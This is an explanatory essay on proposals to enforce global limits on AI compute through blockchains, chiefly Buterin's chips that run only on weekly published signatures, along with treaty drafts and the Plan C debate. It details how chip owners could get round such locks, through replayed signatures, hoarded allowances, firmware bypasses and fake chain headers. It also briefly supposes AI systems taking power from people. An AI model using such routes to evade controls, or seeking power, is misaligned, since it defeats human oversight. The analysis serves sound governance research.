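# Blockchains as a basis for global control of AI: the proposals and their limits

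## What would a global AI control regime have to do, and what is a blockchain?

An AI control regime is a set of rules on who may train or run powerful AI, with the means to detect and stop violations. None exists on a global scale, though researchers have drafted several, usually modeled on arms control, with a treaty, inspectors and an international body in charge. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together, agreeing on its order and contents without a central operator. The best known are Bitcoin and Ethereum, which are used in large part to record who owns digital money.

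Some people who fear dangerous AI also fear whoever would hold the power to restrain it. A few of them have proposed running parts of a control regime on blockchains. No single state or company operates a blockchain, so they hope it could not easily favour one. In the best-known design, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, industrial AI chips would keep running only while several international bodies published a new signature each week.

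### The five jobs of a control regime

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more complete drafts of a global control regime. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI smarter than people until someone can show how to build it safely. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training. Its provisions cover five jobs that any regime would have to do in some form: track where the chips are, monitor what they compute, decide the rules, authorise or refuse use, and punish violations.

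Locating chips is easiest at the factory gate, since very few plants can make them. The trouble lies with those already sold. By May 2026 the world's AI computing power equalled about 20 million Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip that serves as the usual unit of account), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, took stock of how much of this outsiders can trace. Epoch's researchers had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company, but had matched only 15 per cent to a particular facility, in a search that covered only the large ones. Satellites can pick out a data centre of about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. Scher and colleagues would ban any cluster of more than 16 outside monitored facilities,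 which is far below anything a satellite can find. (The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.)

Someone also has to know what the chips compute. From outside, a data centre that answers customers' questions with an existing model looks much like one that is training a forbidden new one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking that an owner's declared uses are accurate from checking that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent ways of doing this. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices that inspectors attach from outside (taps on the data cables and meters on the power supply), and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies). The methods that rely on people could start soon, with uncertain results. They expect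 the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and similarly finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. This is why most proposals fall back on human inspectors. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) would also have inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, so that nobody could swap or modify a chip between visits.

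A control regime needs a standing body to revise its limits, because its central rule is a cap on training computation that becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations (a single addition or multiplication counts as one), a limit that several models of 2025 had already passed. Two of the other drafts in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the ban at 10^27, a thousand times higher. Wherever the limit starts, better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires, by a factor of about three a year on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for five years would allow models with abilities that had once required about 240 times the permitted computation. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the body that revises the limits is an Executive Council,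 which begins with two members, the United States and China.

Authorisation covers activities that the rules allow only with permission. Under the same draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. An official could give that approval on paper. Other proposals would build it into the hardware, so that a chip without a valid licence slows down or stops. Some would divide the power to issue the licence among several parties. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe a shared "start switch" for risky training runs and compare it to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Ansari found no prototype of such a switch for AI and rated the idea speculative.

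Scher and colleagues list diplomacy and economic sanctions as responses to violators, followed by any other means the coalition's members have to disrupt a forbidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten address detection but leave the response to others. This gap is common in the technical literature, and it matters because a regime that detects violations but does not respond to them will not deter anyone.

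### Why the proposals target chips

Modern AI needs data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and in practice it is mostly specialised chips in data centres. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. Heim and colleagues give several reasons why compute is different. It is detectable, because advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical thing, so if one party has it, another does not. It is also quantifiable, because it can be measured in operations per second or by the speed of the links between chips.

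The fourth reason is that very few firms make it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Ownership is also concentrated, though less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Haydn Belfield, one of the researchers behind the compute argument, compared compute to uranium in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Nuclear controls also focus on one vital input that is slow, difficult and expensive to produce.

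Heim and colleagues describe several limits to this argument. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so a specialised model with dangerous abilities might fall below any compute threshold high enough to allow ordinary research. Compute becomes harder to detect and withhold as its cost falls. They also warn that control over compute could entrench authoritarian governments and powerful companies, and this worry leads some people to look for a regime without an owner.

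### A small blockchain, step by step

Suppose nine companies that make, ship and use AI chips want a single list of who owns which chip, and none trusts any other to keep it. One of them, Acorn, sells chip number 17 to another, Birch.

Acorn writes the entry "chip 17 passes from Acorn to Birch" and signs it digitally. A digital signature uses two numbers, a private key that Acorn keeps secret and a public key that everybody knows. Acorn's computer calculates the signature, which is also a number, from the entry and the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the entry, but in practice nobody can produce a matching signature without the private key. If Birch later changes "17" to "18", the check fails.

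The companies then gather signed entries into blocks and link the blocks with hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The slightest change to the text gives a very different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. Suppose the block with Acorn's sale has the hash 8c1f (real hashes are much longer). The next block begins with 8c1f, so its own hash also depends on the sale, and so does the hash of every block after it. If Acorn deletes the sale from its copy, that block's hash changes, perhaps to 02d7, and no longer matches the 8c1f at the start of the next block.

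Hashes expose a forgery unless the forger also recalculates every later block, which Acorn could do in seconds before presenting the result as the original. Hashes also don't stop Acorn from selling chip 17 twice, once to Birch and once to a third company, Cedar, with a valid signature each time. The nine need a way to settle which version of the list counts.

On Ethereum and many other blockchains, validators settle it by voting. Validators are participants that vote on new blocks and have money at stake that they can lose for cheating. Suppose each of the nine companies deposits the same sum, and a block becomes final, meaning that the companies will never reverse it, once two thirds of the stake has voted for it. That takes six votes. If Acorn wants one final block in which Birch owns the chip and another in which Cedar does, the two blocks need twelve votes between them. There are only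 nine voters, so at least three companies must vote for both. Their signatures on the two votes prove that they did, and they lose their deposits. Companies can obstruct the chain more simply, by not voting. If four of the nine stay silent, only five votes remain and no block can become final.

A two-thirds threshold balances these two dangers. If finalizing a block requires votes from a share *q* of the stake, two conflicting blocks can both become final only if at least 2*q* − 1 of the stake votes for both, while more than 1 − *q* of the stake can block finality by not voting. Raising *q* therefore increases the stake needed to cheat but reduces the stake needed to obstruct. When *q* is two thirds, both thresholds are one third of the stake.

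Ethereum does the same on a much larger scale. Each validator deposits at least 32 ether, the network's currency, according to its documentation, *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*. Every 12 seconds the software randomly picks one validator to propose a block and a committee of others to vote on it. Making a block final takes two rounds of well over 600,000 votes each, so the process lasts roughly 13 to 16 minutes, according to Ben Edgington, who coordinates the work on faster finality. Validators had 43.8 million ether staked at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). Anyone who forced through two conflicting histories would lose at least a third of that, or 14.6 million ether, worth about $30 billion at the 10 November price in EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading*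 (2026).

Obstructing Ethereum delays finality but does not halt the chain. Buterin (2024) explained in *Ethereum in 30 minutes* that when validators voting with the majority make up less than two thirds, the network keeps adding blocks but does not make them final. If this lasts for more than about 25 minutes, the software starts to drain the deposits of the other validators until those voting with the majority make up two thirds again. In May 2023, two of the programs that validators run were overloaded by a flood of mostly worthless votes, and Ethereum lost finality twice within days. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*, this went "largely unnoticed by users", but it would have delayed any application that must wait for finality.

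All this machinery protects the record, but it does not ensure that an entry was true in the first place. Nine companies can all agree that Birch has chip 17 while the chip sits in a crate in Acorn's warehouse. Programmers call this the oracle problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included how to detect false data as it is entered in a list of questions to answer before adopting a blockchain. Route Fifty's *Blockchain 101* (2018) reprinted the list.

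### Smart contracts, membership and proofs

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it. Birch could use one to pay Acorn for its chip. Birch deposits the money, and the program sends it to Acorn once the sale is recorded, or returns it after thirty days if no sale has been recorded. Every validator runs the same program on the same data and votes only for blocks with the right result, so neither company can stop the payment halfway. A contract can also use a threshold signature rule, which requires a minimum number of signatures, for instance from any two of three named inspectors. A contract acts only on what is on the chain, so it will pay for a chip that never arrived if the chain records a delivery.

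Ethereum is a public chain, which anyone may help to run. The nine companies use a permissioned ledger, which only approved members run. Route Fifty's *NIST examines blockchain misconceptions* (2018) drew on a draft NIST guide to make the same distinction, countering the common belief that no one controls a blockchain. Somebody has to decide who may join a permissioned ledger. A group of treaty states might welcome that, but it brings back some of the central power that advocates of blockchains wanted to avoid.

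A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a textbook illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green one that look identical to him, and a friend claims she can tell them apart. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, the chance of twenty right answers in a row would be about one in a million, yet he still doesn't know which ball is red. With modern versions, someone can run a program on secret data and publish the result with a short proof that it is correct. In principle, a company could prove that a training run stayed below 10^24 operations without showing its code or data to anyone. But producing the proof takes much more computing than the original calculation, and Ansari cites Yonadav Shavit, who designed an early scheme for checking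 AI training and judged the method too inefficient at that scale.

Attestation is a signed statement from a piece of hardware about what it is or what it is running. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic control software carries the manufacturer's signature, and on request it signs a report on its identity and the software it has loaded. An outsider can check the report without visiting the building. (Ethereum's documentation uses the same word for validators' votes, which are different.) Nvidia's H100 can already do this, but its protected mode does not cover jobs that run across many chips, as Ansari points out, and the largest training runs use thousands. The outsider must also trust the manufacturer and believe that the owner has not opened the chip and extracted the key. Experts disagree about how well hardware could resist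 a determined state. Those whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars for a workable system to "total impossibility".

### What a blockchain might add to each job

The question is how much of a control regime's work these tools could do. They could plausibly help with each job, though a closer look may show that they don't, and each job also includes work that no shared record can do.

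| Job | What a blockchain might contribute | What it plainly cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Know where the chips are | A common register of chips and sales that no member can quietly rewrite | Inspect a building, or find a chip that nobody registered |
| Know what they compute | A public place to lodge attestations and check zero-knowledge proofs | See a workload that the owner never declared |
| Decide the rules | Votes that everyone can count, and code that applies the result | Judge which AI is dangerous, or make a losing state accept the vote |
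| Authorise or refuse use | Signed permissions that every chip can read, valid only if enough named parties sign | Stop a chip that has no lock, or one whose owner has removed it |
| Punish violations | Automatic loss of money that the parties deposited in advance | Seize a chip, cut off the power or impose sanctions |

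## Why would anyone prefer a neutral network to a state or a company?

A ministry or company could keep most of a control regime's records in an ordinary database, which would be cheaper and faster than a blockchain. The reason to prefer a blockchain is political, since someone who trusted a particular government or company to restrain AI fairly would have little use for one.

The case for doing without such trust comes mainly from Vitalik Buterin, in essays he published between 2020 and 2026. It has four premises:

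1. AI that nobody controls may be catastrophic.
2. Whoever holds the controls is also a source of danger.
3. Limits should therefore bind everyone equally, including those who write them.
4. A mechanism that visibly favours nobody can apply such limits.

### Danger from AI and danger from its controllers

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, joined a debate started by the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technology and markets. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. Life expectancy had risen enormously over a century that included two world wars, and he thought that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm. But he thought AI was different enough from other technologies to deserve unusual care.

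He had also run online polls asking whether, if a technology were too dangerous for general use, people would rather give one party a monopoly on it or have everybody wait ten years. Respondents on three platforms overwhelmingly chose to wait, whichever of three candidates was proposed as the monopolist. People who answer an Ethereum founder's polls are probably warier of central power than most, so the results are poor evidence about the public, though they do show how strongly his own audience feels.

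His alternative was d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities. He sees the two aims as connected because free societies do best where defence is easy, whereas if attack is easy, people tend to fight until the strongest rules.

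Critics who worried about AI safety replied that this was a plan for the next half-century, when superintelligence might be six years away. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling objection he had received and admitted that he had offered no particular way to slow anything down. He then discussed two ways, the milder being legal liability for harm that AI causes. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years, which he called a soft pause. Buterin, the best-known advocate of a neutral limit on chips, therefore supports it only conditionally. He also thinks it would be temporary, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

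Much of Buterin's distrust of ordinary regulation concerns armed forces. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that a government's safety rules would by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union's AI Act does exclude systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. He sees a similar problem with export controls, which assume that one side deserves trust and the other does not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its computers. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of a single dominant power.

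His historical evidence is weaker. He argued that central authorities are often the source of risk, and gave three examples from Covid: government-funded virus research may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive public health measures caused a lasting backlash. Only the first would show authorities creating the danger, and nobody has established that it happened. In the other two, officials handled a danger badly, which a decentralised body could also do.

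### Why not simply give AI to everyone?

Other people who fear concentrated power favour wide access to AI over limits on it. A loose movement for "decentralised AI" wants such access, often with no restrictions. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, similarly argues for spreading AI's abilities broadly because he considers concentrated power the greatest risk.

Buterin shares that fear, but in 2025 he criticised much of the movement for paying too little attention to defence. If attack is easier than defence, giving everyone powerful AI creates a constant risk of catastrophe. Someone could then offer protection and stay in charge for good, so on this view a world without limits may end up with the kind of ruler the movement wanted to avoid. Wide access also does not obviously help if AI systems take power from people in general.

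Buterin has since moved somewhat closer to the movement. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he expressed sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, which publish the trained numbers (weights) that make up a model so that anyone can run it. He argued that open models would reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people defensive tools, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). This is compatible with a limit on compute, because everyone could use the same models on whatever chips the limit left running. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, so if an open model proved dangerous, limiting the chips would be one of the few controls left.

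### Four rules for a neutral mechanism

For a limit to bind both a superpower's army and a start-up, each needs some assurance that the other is not exempt. Buterin had already described the property he wanted in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020). A mechanism is credibly neutral if people can easily see, just from its design, that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. For example, a rule that pays 2 ether to whoever mines a block is credibly neutral, but a rule that pays Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not, even if Bob deserves the money.

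The essay, which also appears in Buterin's book *Proof of Stake*, contains four rules for building such a mechanism:

1. Don't write particular people or outcomes into it.
2. Make the code public, and let anyone check that it runs as written.
3. Keep it simple.
4. Don't change it too often.

He had blockchains, markets and social media in mind. A limit on AI compute, such as the cap of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is a harder case.

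The cap names nobody, so it seems to satisfy the rule against writing in particular people, but the institutions around it do not. The council that could revise the cap would begin with only the United States and China, and a scheme that depends on weekly signatures needs somebody to name the signers. Equal rules can also have unequal effects. Buterin concedes that neutrality is never total, since mining rewards favour people with cheap electricity. A training cap would likewise favour any company that had already trained a larger model and was allowed to keep it.

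The ban on writing in outcomes is a deeper problem for a training cap. In most of his examples, such as auctions, elections and markets, the participants supply the information that determines the result. Charlie's widgets fail in a market because customers stop buying them, not because the rules say they must. A training cap fixes its result in advance, because its purpose is to prevent certain models from existing. In this respect it resembles a speed limit, which can be fair but still requires drivers to trust whoever sets it and whoever enforces it.

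At present, a cap is weakest on public verification. The rule would be public, but hardly anyone could check whether a data centre had obeyed it. One proposal is to combine blockchains with zero-knowledge proofs, which would protect AI companies' secrets but still require too much computation for a large training run. In the meantime, the public would have to trust inspectors to do the checking.

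A rule with fifty interacting parameters probably has some setting that helps its designer's friends, and such a setting is much harder to find when there are only one or two parameters. But this argument works best when the rule covers a great many people. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so a single number, such as a cap on the computation used in a training run, may be enough to pick a winner. Suppose one company's largest planned run takes 3 × 10^26 operations and its rival's takes 8 × 10^26. A cap of 5 × 10^26 would stop only the rival's run, even though the rule names neither company.

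The rule would also become more complicated, because it would have to specify whether to count further training of a finished model, or the computing a model does while answering questions. Each such decision adds a parameter that someone could use to hide a favour.

The rule against frequent changes is the hardest to reconcile with a cap. He dislikes revisions because each one lets the people in charge adjust the mechanism when they know more about whom it will help. But a cap has to fall as algorithms improve. One solution is to fix the revisions in advance. The cap could fall by a factor of three every year, in line with the historical trend, from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, without any official having to decide. This would work only as well as the trend predicted future progress. If algorithms improved tenfold in a year, the schedule would permit some of the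 training it was meant to prevent, and if they stalled, it would ban harmless work.

### Someone still has to choose the number

None of the four rules specifies the number. The numbers in existing drafts of an international agreement differ by a factor of a thousand, so whoever sets it would have wide discretion.

Buterin himself has criticised a fixed threshold. SB-1047, a proposed California law, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He did not accept the common complaint that the bill threatened open-source AI, but in retrospect he thought it was too closely tied to the technology of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers began to shift their spending from training models to running them.

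His soft pause needs no limit on the size of a training run, because it would cut the supply of compute for everyone at once. He preferred to do this in hardware partly because a purely legal shutdown could end up exempting militaries. But people would still have to decide which chips count as industrial and when the danger is great enough to justify a pause.

A vote could settle such questions, but only after someone had decided who votes. One vote per state favours small states, one per person favours India and China, and one per chip favours a few American companies. A blockchain can count votes accurately under any of these rules, but it provides no reason to choose one rule over another.

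Buterin argues that a mechanism must be effective as well as neutral. Patents, he notes, are neutral, but many people think they work terribly. Where nobody has found a neutral solution, he would accept a less neutral one for a while, with safeguards such as an expiry date unless people renew it. He was thinking of payments to software developers, where little goes wrong if the scheme lapses. Letting a limit on dangerous AI lapse could do more harm, so its designers would have to weigh the risk of ending it too early against the risk of creating a permanent power.

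### The dispute over Plan C

Some people who fear AI as much as Buterin does would rather rely on a careful company. The essayist Scott Alexander made this case in "Against SURA" in autumn 2026. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies worried about AI should stop building it, and that their employees should resign, whatever their competitors do.

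*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument before disputing much of it. Alexander calls work towards a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He prefers Plan A, but thinks it will probably fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. In Plan C, as Buterin describes it, companies that care about safety build up a lead over those that don't. Near the point of real danger, they pause together and use the lead to make one AI safe, then release it just before the others catch up. If the careful companies stopped today, they would have no lead to use.

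Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that safety measures such as extra monitoring and delays cost money, and that companies can afford them only if they have a lead over the trailing companies and some market power. This challenges the premise that limits should bind everyone equally. Equal treatment makes sense when nobody can tell who deserves trust. But if the careful companies can be identified, slowing everyone equally may waste their advantage, particularly if the careless ones find ways around the limit.

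Buterin replied with an idea from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander had distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work as well for bad people as for good, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which favour whoever is right. Buterin sees Plan C as the opposite of those ideals because it rests on the reasoning that AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. He found the same reasoning in a much cruder post by an American entrepreneur. He also doubts that conflicts usually have a good side and a bad one. He thinks both sides often have sound reasons to believe they are right, and both may be ruined if neither shows restraint.

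Buterin also expects Plan C to be self-defeating. If several laboratories adopted it, each might treat the others' speed or looser safeguards as a threat, and the careful companies would end up racing one another, as EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported. He would prefer to split a powerful model's weights among several countries, so that no single organisation held them all. He objected that the laboratories' plans for sharing the gains would mainly benefit their own countries' citizens and leave everyone else with no enforceable claim.

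Alexander answered that his first choice had always been a mutual pause that included governments, and his second a pause among the careful companies. He objected only to surrendering if both failed. He wrote that war is evil, but that he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quoted this reply and offered a different comparison. In it, Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asked whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

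Pace's comparison is closer than the one with Ukraine in one respect, because Ukraine is defending what it already has, while a company that builds superintelligence would acquire a power nobody has ever held. But his story includes a government that can arrest both groups. The AI race has no such government, and if it did, there would be little need for Plan C.

A company also has options between racing and surrender. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a soft pause, in which a company stops work on more capable models and resumes if others do not follow its example. Meanwhile, its staff would work on safety and products. Plan C may gain very little time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic, which is often associated with Plan C, will end up with a lead of less than a month. That is one outsider's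 guess, but a soft pause would last at least twelve times as long.

Alexander and Buterin disagree less about neutral limits than the tone of their exchange suggests, since Alexander would also prefer a mutual pause. They disagree about what to do without one. Alexander has a strong point here, because a neutral network can restrain only those whose chips are subject to it, so it offers no fallback if the major powers refuse to join.

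### Legitimacy and force

Another objection is that only governments should restrain AI, and only they can. They have courts, police and armies, and in a democracy voters can remove them, whereas nobody elected Ethereum's validators. Events in 2026 also gave people reason to want public authority. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public body would receive reports or impose penalties. Even some of the companies' leaders want legislation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a five-part outline of what it should contain (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

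Buterin's answer is legitimacy, which he treats as a kind of common knowledge. People must be able to see that a mechanism is fair and that everyone else can see it too, because nobody wants to depend on something that others may abandon. Governments also need this acceptance. It is scarce between rivals, so a neutral mechanism might help there. China is unlikely to take an American official's word that American laboratories are obeying a limit, but it might accept a record that its own experts could check.

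This explains why people might accept a rule, but not who had the right to make it. Neutrality is also not the only way to win acceptance. The UN Charter plainly breaks the rule against naming people, since it names five permanent members of the Security Council and gives each a veto. Yet nearly every state accepts that the Council can impose sanctions.

Buterin also says neutrality should be so obvious that even a relatively uneducated observer can see it, despite hostile propaganda. His favoured tools may not meet that standard, because very few people can read a smart contract or follow a zero-knowledge proof. The rest would have to trust experts, much as they now trust the officials who count votes, and most people understand vote-counting better.

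The argument for governments is weaker at the global scale, because no government answers to the whole world. A council run by the United States and China might have all the force it needed, but people in Brazil or Nigeria could not vote it out. Even if those people had no part in writing a rule, they might value one that the two powers could not quietly bend.

Force is harder for a network to replace, and Buterin's proposals rely on institutions that have it. Liability rules need courts to enforce them, and the random inspections he mentions need inspectors with the authority to enter a site.

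## How would chips that need published weekly signatures work?

In January 2025 Buterin briefly sketched a scheme that builds the restriction into the hardware, so that nobody has to send police to a data centre to switch it off. Each new industrial AI chip would carry a trusted component that let it run only while it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no ties to a military. Buterin did not name the bodies or specify the component, so the details have to come from engineers who have designed similar locks for other purposes, chiefly export control.

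### From signature to running chip

Suppose that every Monday each of the three bodies uses its private key to sign a short message, such as "AI chips may run in week 40 of 2031". Data centres download the three signatures and pass them to their chips. The component in each chip holds the matching public keys, checks the signatures and keeps the chip running for another week. Any one body can start a soft pause by declining to sign. The chips stop when the current permission runs out, and they start again once all three bodies have signed a new message.

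The permission has to expire because a chip's owner could block an order to stop. As Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the owner controls what information reaches the chip. A lock that closes when a signal fails to arrive is called a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

Earlier designs used the same principle to switch off particular chips. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a licence is a small file that names one chip and gives it an allowance, for example 10^15 ticks of its internal clock. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, that allowance lasts about a week. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords. Engineers call the method offline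 licensing because the chip needs no internet connection and the owner can deliver the file by any route. If a regulator learns that someone has smuggled a chip, it stops issuing licences for that chip.

### All or nothing

In Buterin's proposal, the signed message isn't specific to any chip, so signatures that work on one chip work on all of them. The three bodies therefore cannot stop one company's chips without stopping everyone's.

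During a pause, the three bodies could secretly sign a message and give it to only one army. Every other chip would accept the same signatures, but nobody else would have them. If the bodies had not done this, they would also find it hard to prove. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it, but proving that a party never signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds its private key.

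An optional extra in Buterin's sketch closes the gap. The chip would also demand a proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. The three bodies could still sign in secret, but no chip would respond until they published the signatures, and then any owner could copy them. (The proof would have to cover the readable signatures, since an encrypted copy would be no use to anyone without the key.)

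The blockchain's only role in the design is therefore to stop the signers from secretly authorising a favoured user during a pause. The signatures alone control whether the chips run, and would do so equally well if the three bodies sent them by email. But the blockchain's role matters for the fear that motivates the scheme. If one power took control of all three signers during a pause and had them sign, its rivals' chips would restart along with its own.

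The guarantee covers only chips that have the lock. A government could order a batch without the lock, or with different public keys in it. Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch this. If 1 per cent of chips lacked the lock, a random sample of 300 would include at least one 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors would need to draw that sample from all the world's industrial chips, including those on military bases.

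All-or-nothing control also cannot punish one violator alone, and a pause would stop a hospital's chips along with an AI laboratory's. Buterin's target of a 90 to 99 per cent cut in computing would leave some in use, but a lock that stops every chip it controls would leave only consumer devices and older hardware. A lock could instead slow the chips down. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, a 99 per cent cut matching the upper end of Buterin's range.

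Petrie and colleagues suggest another way to make the lock less strict, a "baseline ruleset" that would work like a bill of rights. Chips without a current licence could still run in small clusters, or run programs that the authorities had approved as safe. But it would be hard to make owners replace the baseline, so any loophole in it might be permanent. A list of approved programs would also give somebody the power to grant exceptions, a power that Buterin's design was meant to remove.

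### What the lock depends on

A chip in a sealed building receives only the data its owner gives it, so the owner could keep presenting last week's signatures. To prevent this, the chip needs a way to measure when a week has passed. Petrie and Aarne mention two, a secure real-time clock or a counter of the chip's own operations.

With a counter, owners could save up running time. If each weekly message entitles a chip to one week's worth of operations, whenever it performs them, a company that expects a pause could buy twice as many chips as it needs, leave half idle for a year and keep the 52 messages. When the pause begins, the idle chips could run for a year. In 2024 Petrie proposed that regulators ask for evidence that a chip had used its old licences before they issue more. That works only if regulators license chips one at a time, so it would not work in Buterin's scheme. A real-time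 clock prevents hoarding, but it has to keep correct time inside a device whose owner may want it to be wrong.

Another common defence against reused permissions is a nonce, a random number that the chip generates and the next licence must contain. In Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each lock accepts only a licence made for its latest nonce. This prevents both replay and hoarding, but it ties each licence to one device, so signers can refuse to license particular devices.

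In principle, a data centre could combine its chips' nonces into one hash and post it on a blockchain. Each chip would then check that its nonce had gone into a block that also recorded the current week's signatures. This would show that the block was recent without revealing to the signers whose chips were checking. The drawback is that some data must leave the building. Petrie warns that even the 10 kilobytes or so his design sends out may worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected for security. A plain weekly broadcast avoids this problem, because a one-way link can carry it in.

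The component also needs the public keys of the bodies whose signatures it accepts. Petrie would build these keys into the circuit, where nobody can change them by mistake or on purpose. But if one of the three bodies lost its private key or ceased to exist, every chip would stop permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the private keys in several places. Petrie and Aarne would instead let a set number of parties approve updates, including changes to the list of signers, which gives the real power to whoever can change the list.

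The manufacturer may already have that power. Today's chips run whatever firmware (basic control software) their maker has signed. If the lock were part of the firmware, Nvidia could sign a version without it for one customer, or a government could order Nvidia to. The scheme would stay all-or-nothing only if firmware updates needed the same approval and publication as the weekly message.

### Recognising the real blockchain

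Buterin's proof of publication also requires the component to distinguish the real chain from a fake one made up by the owner. A computer that keeps a full copy of a blockchain downloads every block and rechecks every transaction, which is far too much work for a small part of a chip. A light client is a program that checks only block headers, which are short summaries of the blocks, and relies on other people's signatures to identify genuine headers.

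On Ethereum, those signatures come from the sync committee, a random sample of 512 validators. According to Ethereum's *sync protocol*, a new committee takes over about every 27 hours. A light client accepts a header if at least two thirds of the committee, or 342 members, have signed it. The header also commits to the membership of the next committee, so the client can follow the chain from one committee to the next.

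This is a weaker guarantee than the one full validators provide. The committee contains about 0.06 per cent of Ethereum's 901,505 active validators, according to a proposal on Ethereum's website, and its members lose nothing if they sign a header for a chain that does not exist. Kissling (2024) warned in *EIP-7657* that if two thirds of the committee were dishonest, they could make light clients accept a false header, and perhaps keep control of the committees those clients would recognise afterwards. He proposed a penalty, but the proposal is marked as stagnant. Even if Ethereum adopted it, the committee's 512 members would together have 16,384 ether at stake at the minimum deposit of 32 ether each, whereas validators who finalised two conflicting blocks would lose more than 14 million.

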